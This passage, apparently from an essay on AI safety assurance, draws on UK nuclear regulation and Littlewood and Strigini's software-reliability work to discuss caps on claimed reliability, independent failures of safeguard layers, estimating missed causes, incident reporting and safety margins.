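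A cap prevents exaggerated claims, but it doesn't make the layers safer. Developers might also treat the cap as a level they had achieved, even if their tests supported only a weaker claim. The nuclear figures are a poor guide to setting a cap for AI, since ONR has far more experience with safety equipment and handles terrorism and other malicious acts under separate security duties. An AI regulator would have to specify what kind of attacker its cap assumed.

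Other writers had credited Littlewood and Strigini with proposing limits of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, but the two said in 2011 that they had not. They thought it would be absurd to apply the same limit to all safety software, which ranges from a few lines of code to national air traffic control.

Caps on the reliability that can be claimed for a single system also give developers a reason to claim that their systems fail independently. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant had to fail no more than once in ten million demands. According to Littlewood and Strigini, a later proposed reactor required no more than one failure in a billion. Under ONR's usual cap, an operator could support such a figure only by combining separate systems and showing that they do not fail together.

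### Separate teams, incident reports and margins

ONR lists separate design teams as one form of diversity. It also expects an independent assessment of complex equipment, where warranted, if reliability data is unavailable. Separate review teams can correct for the developer's interest in the result and for mistakes specific to one group.

Comparing two teams' lists can also give a rough estimate of how many shared causes both have missed. Suppose each team lists ten causes and eight appear on both lists. The second team found eight of the first team's ten, which suggests that it finds about 80% of all causes. If its own ten are 80% of the total, there would be 12 or 13 causes, and the teams have found 12 between them. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate the size of animal populations. The method assumes that the teams overlook causes independently. If some causes are hard for everyone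 to notice, the estimate will be too low, for the same reason that Eckhardt and Lee's separately written programs fail together.

Incident reports can reveal causes that no team listed, because they describe the system in use rather than a reviewer's model of it. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini regretted that engineers had documented so little about how well software and safety methods had worked over the previous 20 years. Sharing this experience between companies would help reveal unknown causes and correct outdated reviews, but usually only after something had gone wrong.

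Reports also cover only failures that someone notices. If people notice and report one joint failure in ten, a million harmful requests with no reports would support an upper bound on the joint failure rate of about one in 33,000, instead of one in 333,000. A long record of good service can also end suddenly. Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

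ONR expects operators to include a margin for uncertainty when they rely on safety measures to make a sequence of faults less likely. An AI developer could similarly assume that its joint failure rate is several times the measured rate and decide whether a release would still be acceptable. The margin would allow for a grader that misses some failures or a modest change in what users ask, but it would not be enough if an unknown cause or a new jailbreak defeated every layer at once. The size of the margin would also be a matter of judgement.

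Littlewood and Strigini suggest arranging a system's surroundings so that safety doesn't depend on extremely reliable software. A developer could offer a dangerous ability only to customers it has vetted, or rely partly on controls over the materials needed to make a weapon. These measures could still help if every layer around the model failed for an unforeseen reason. But attackers can steal a vetted customer's account, and some cyberattacks need no controlled materials.

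If the evidence still doesn't support the reliability a use requires, Littlewood and Strigini see two honest options. Society can decide not to use the system or accept a less demanding requirement, at least at first. They regard the second choice as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, which technical evidence can inform but not settle.
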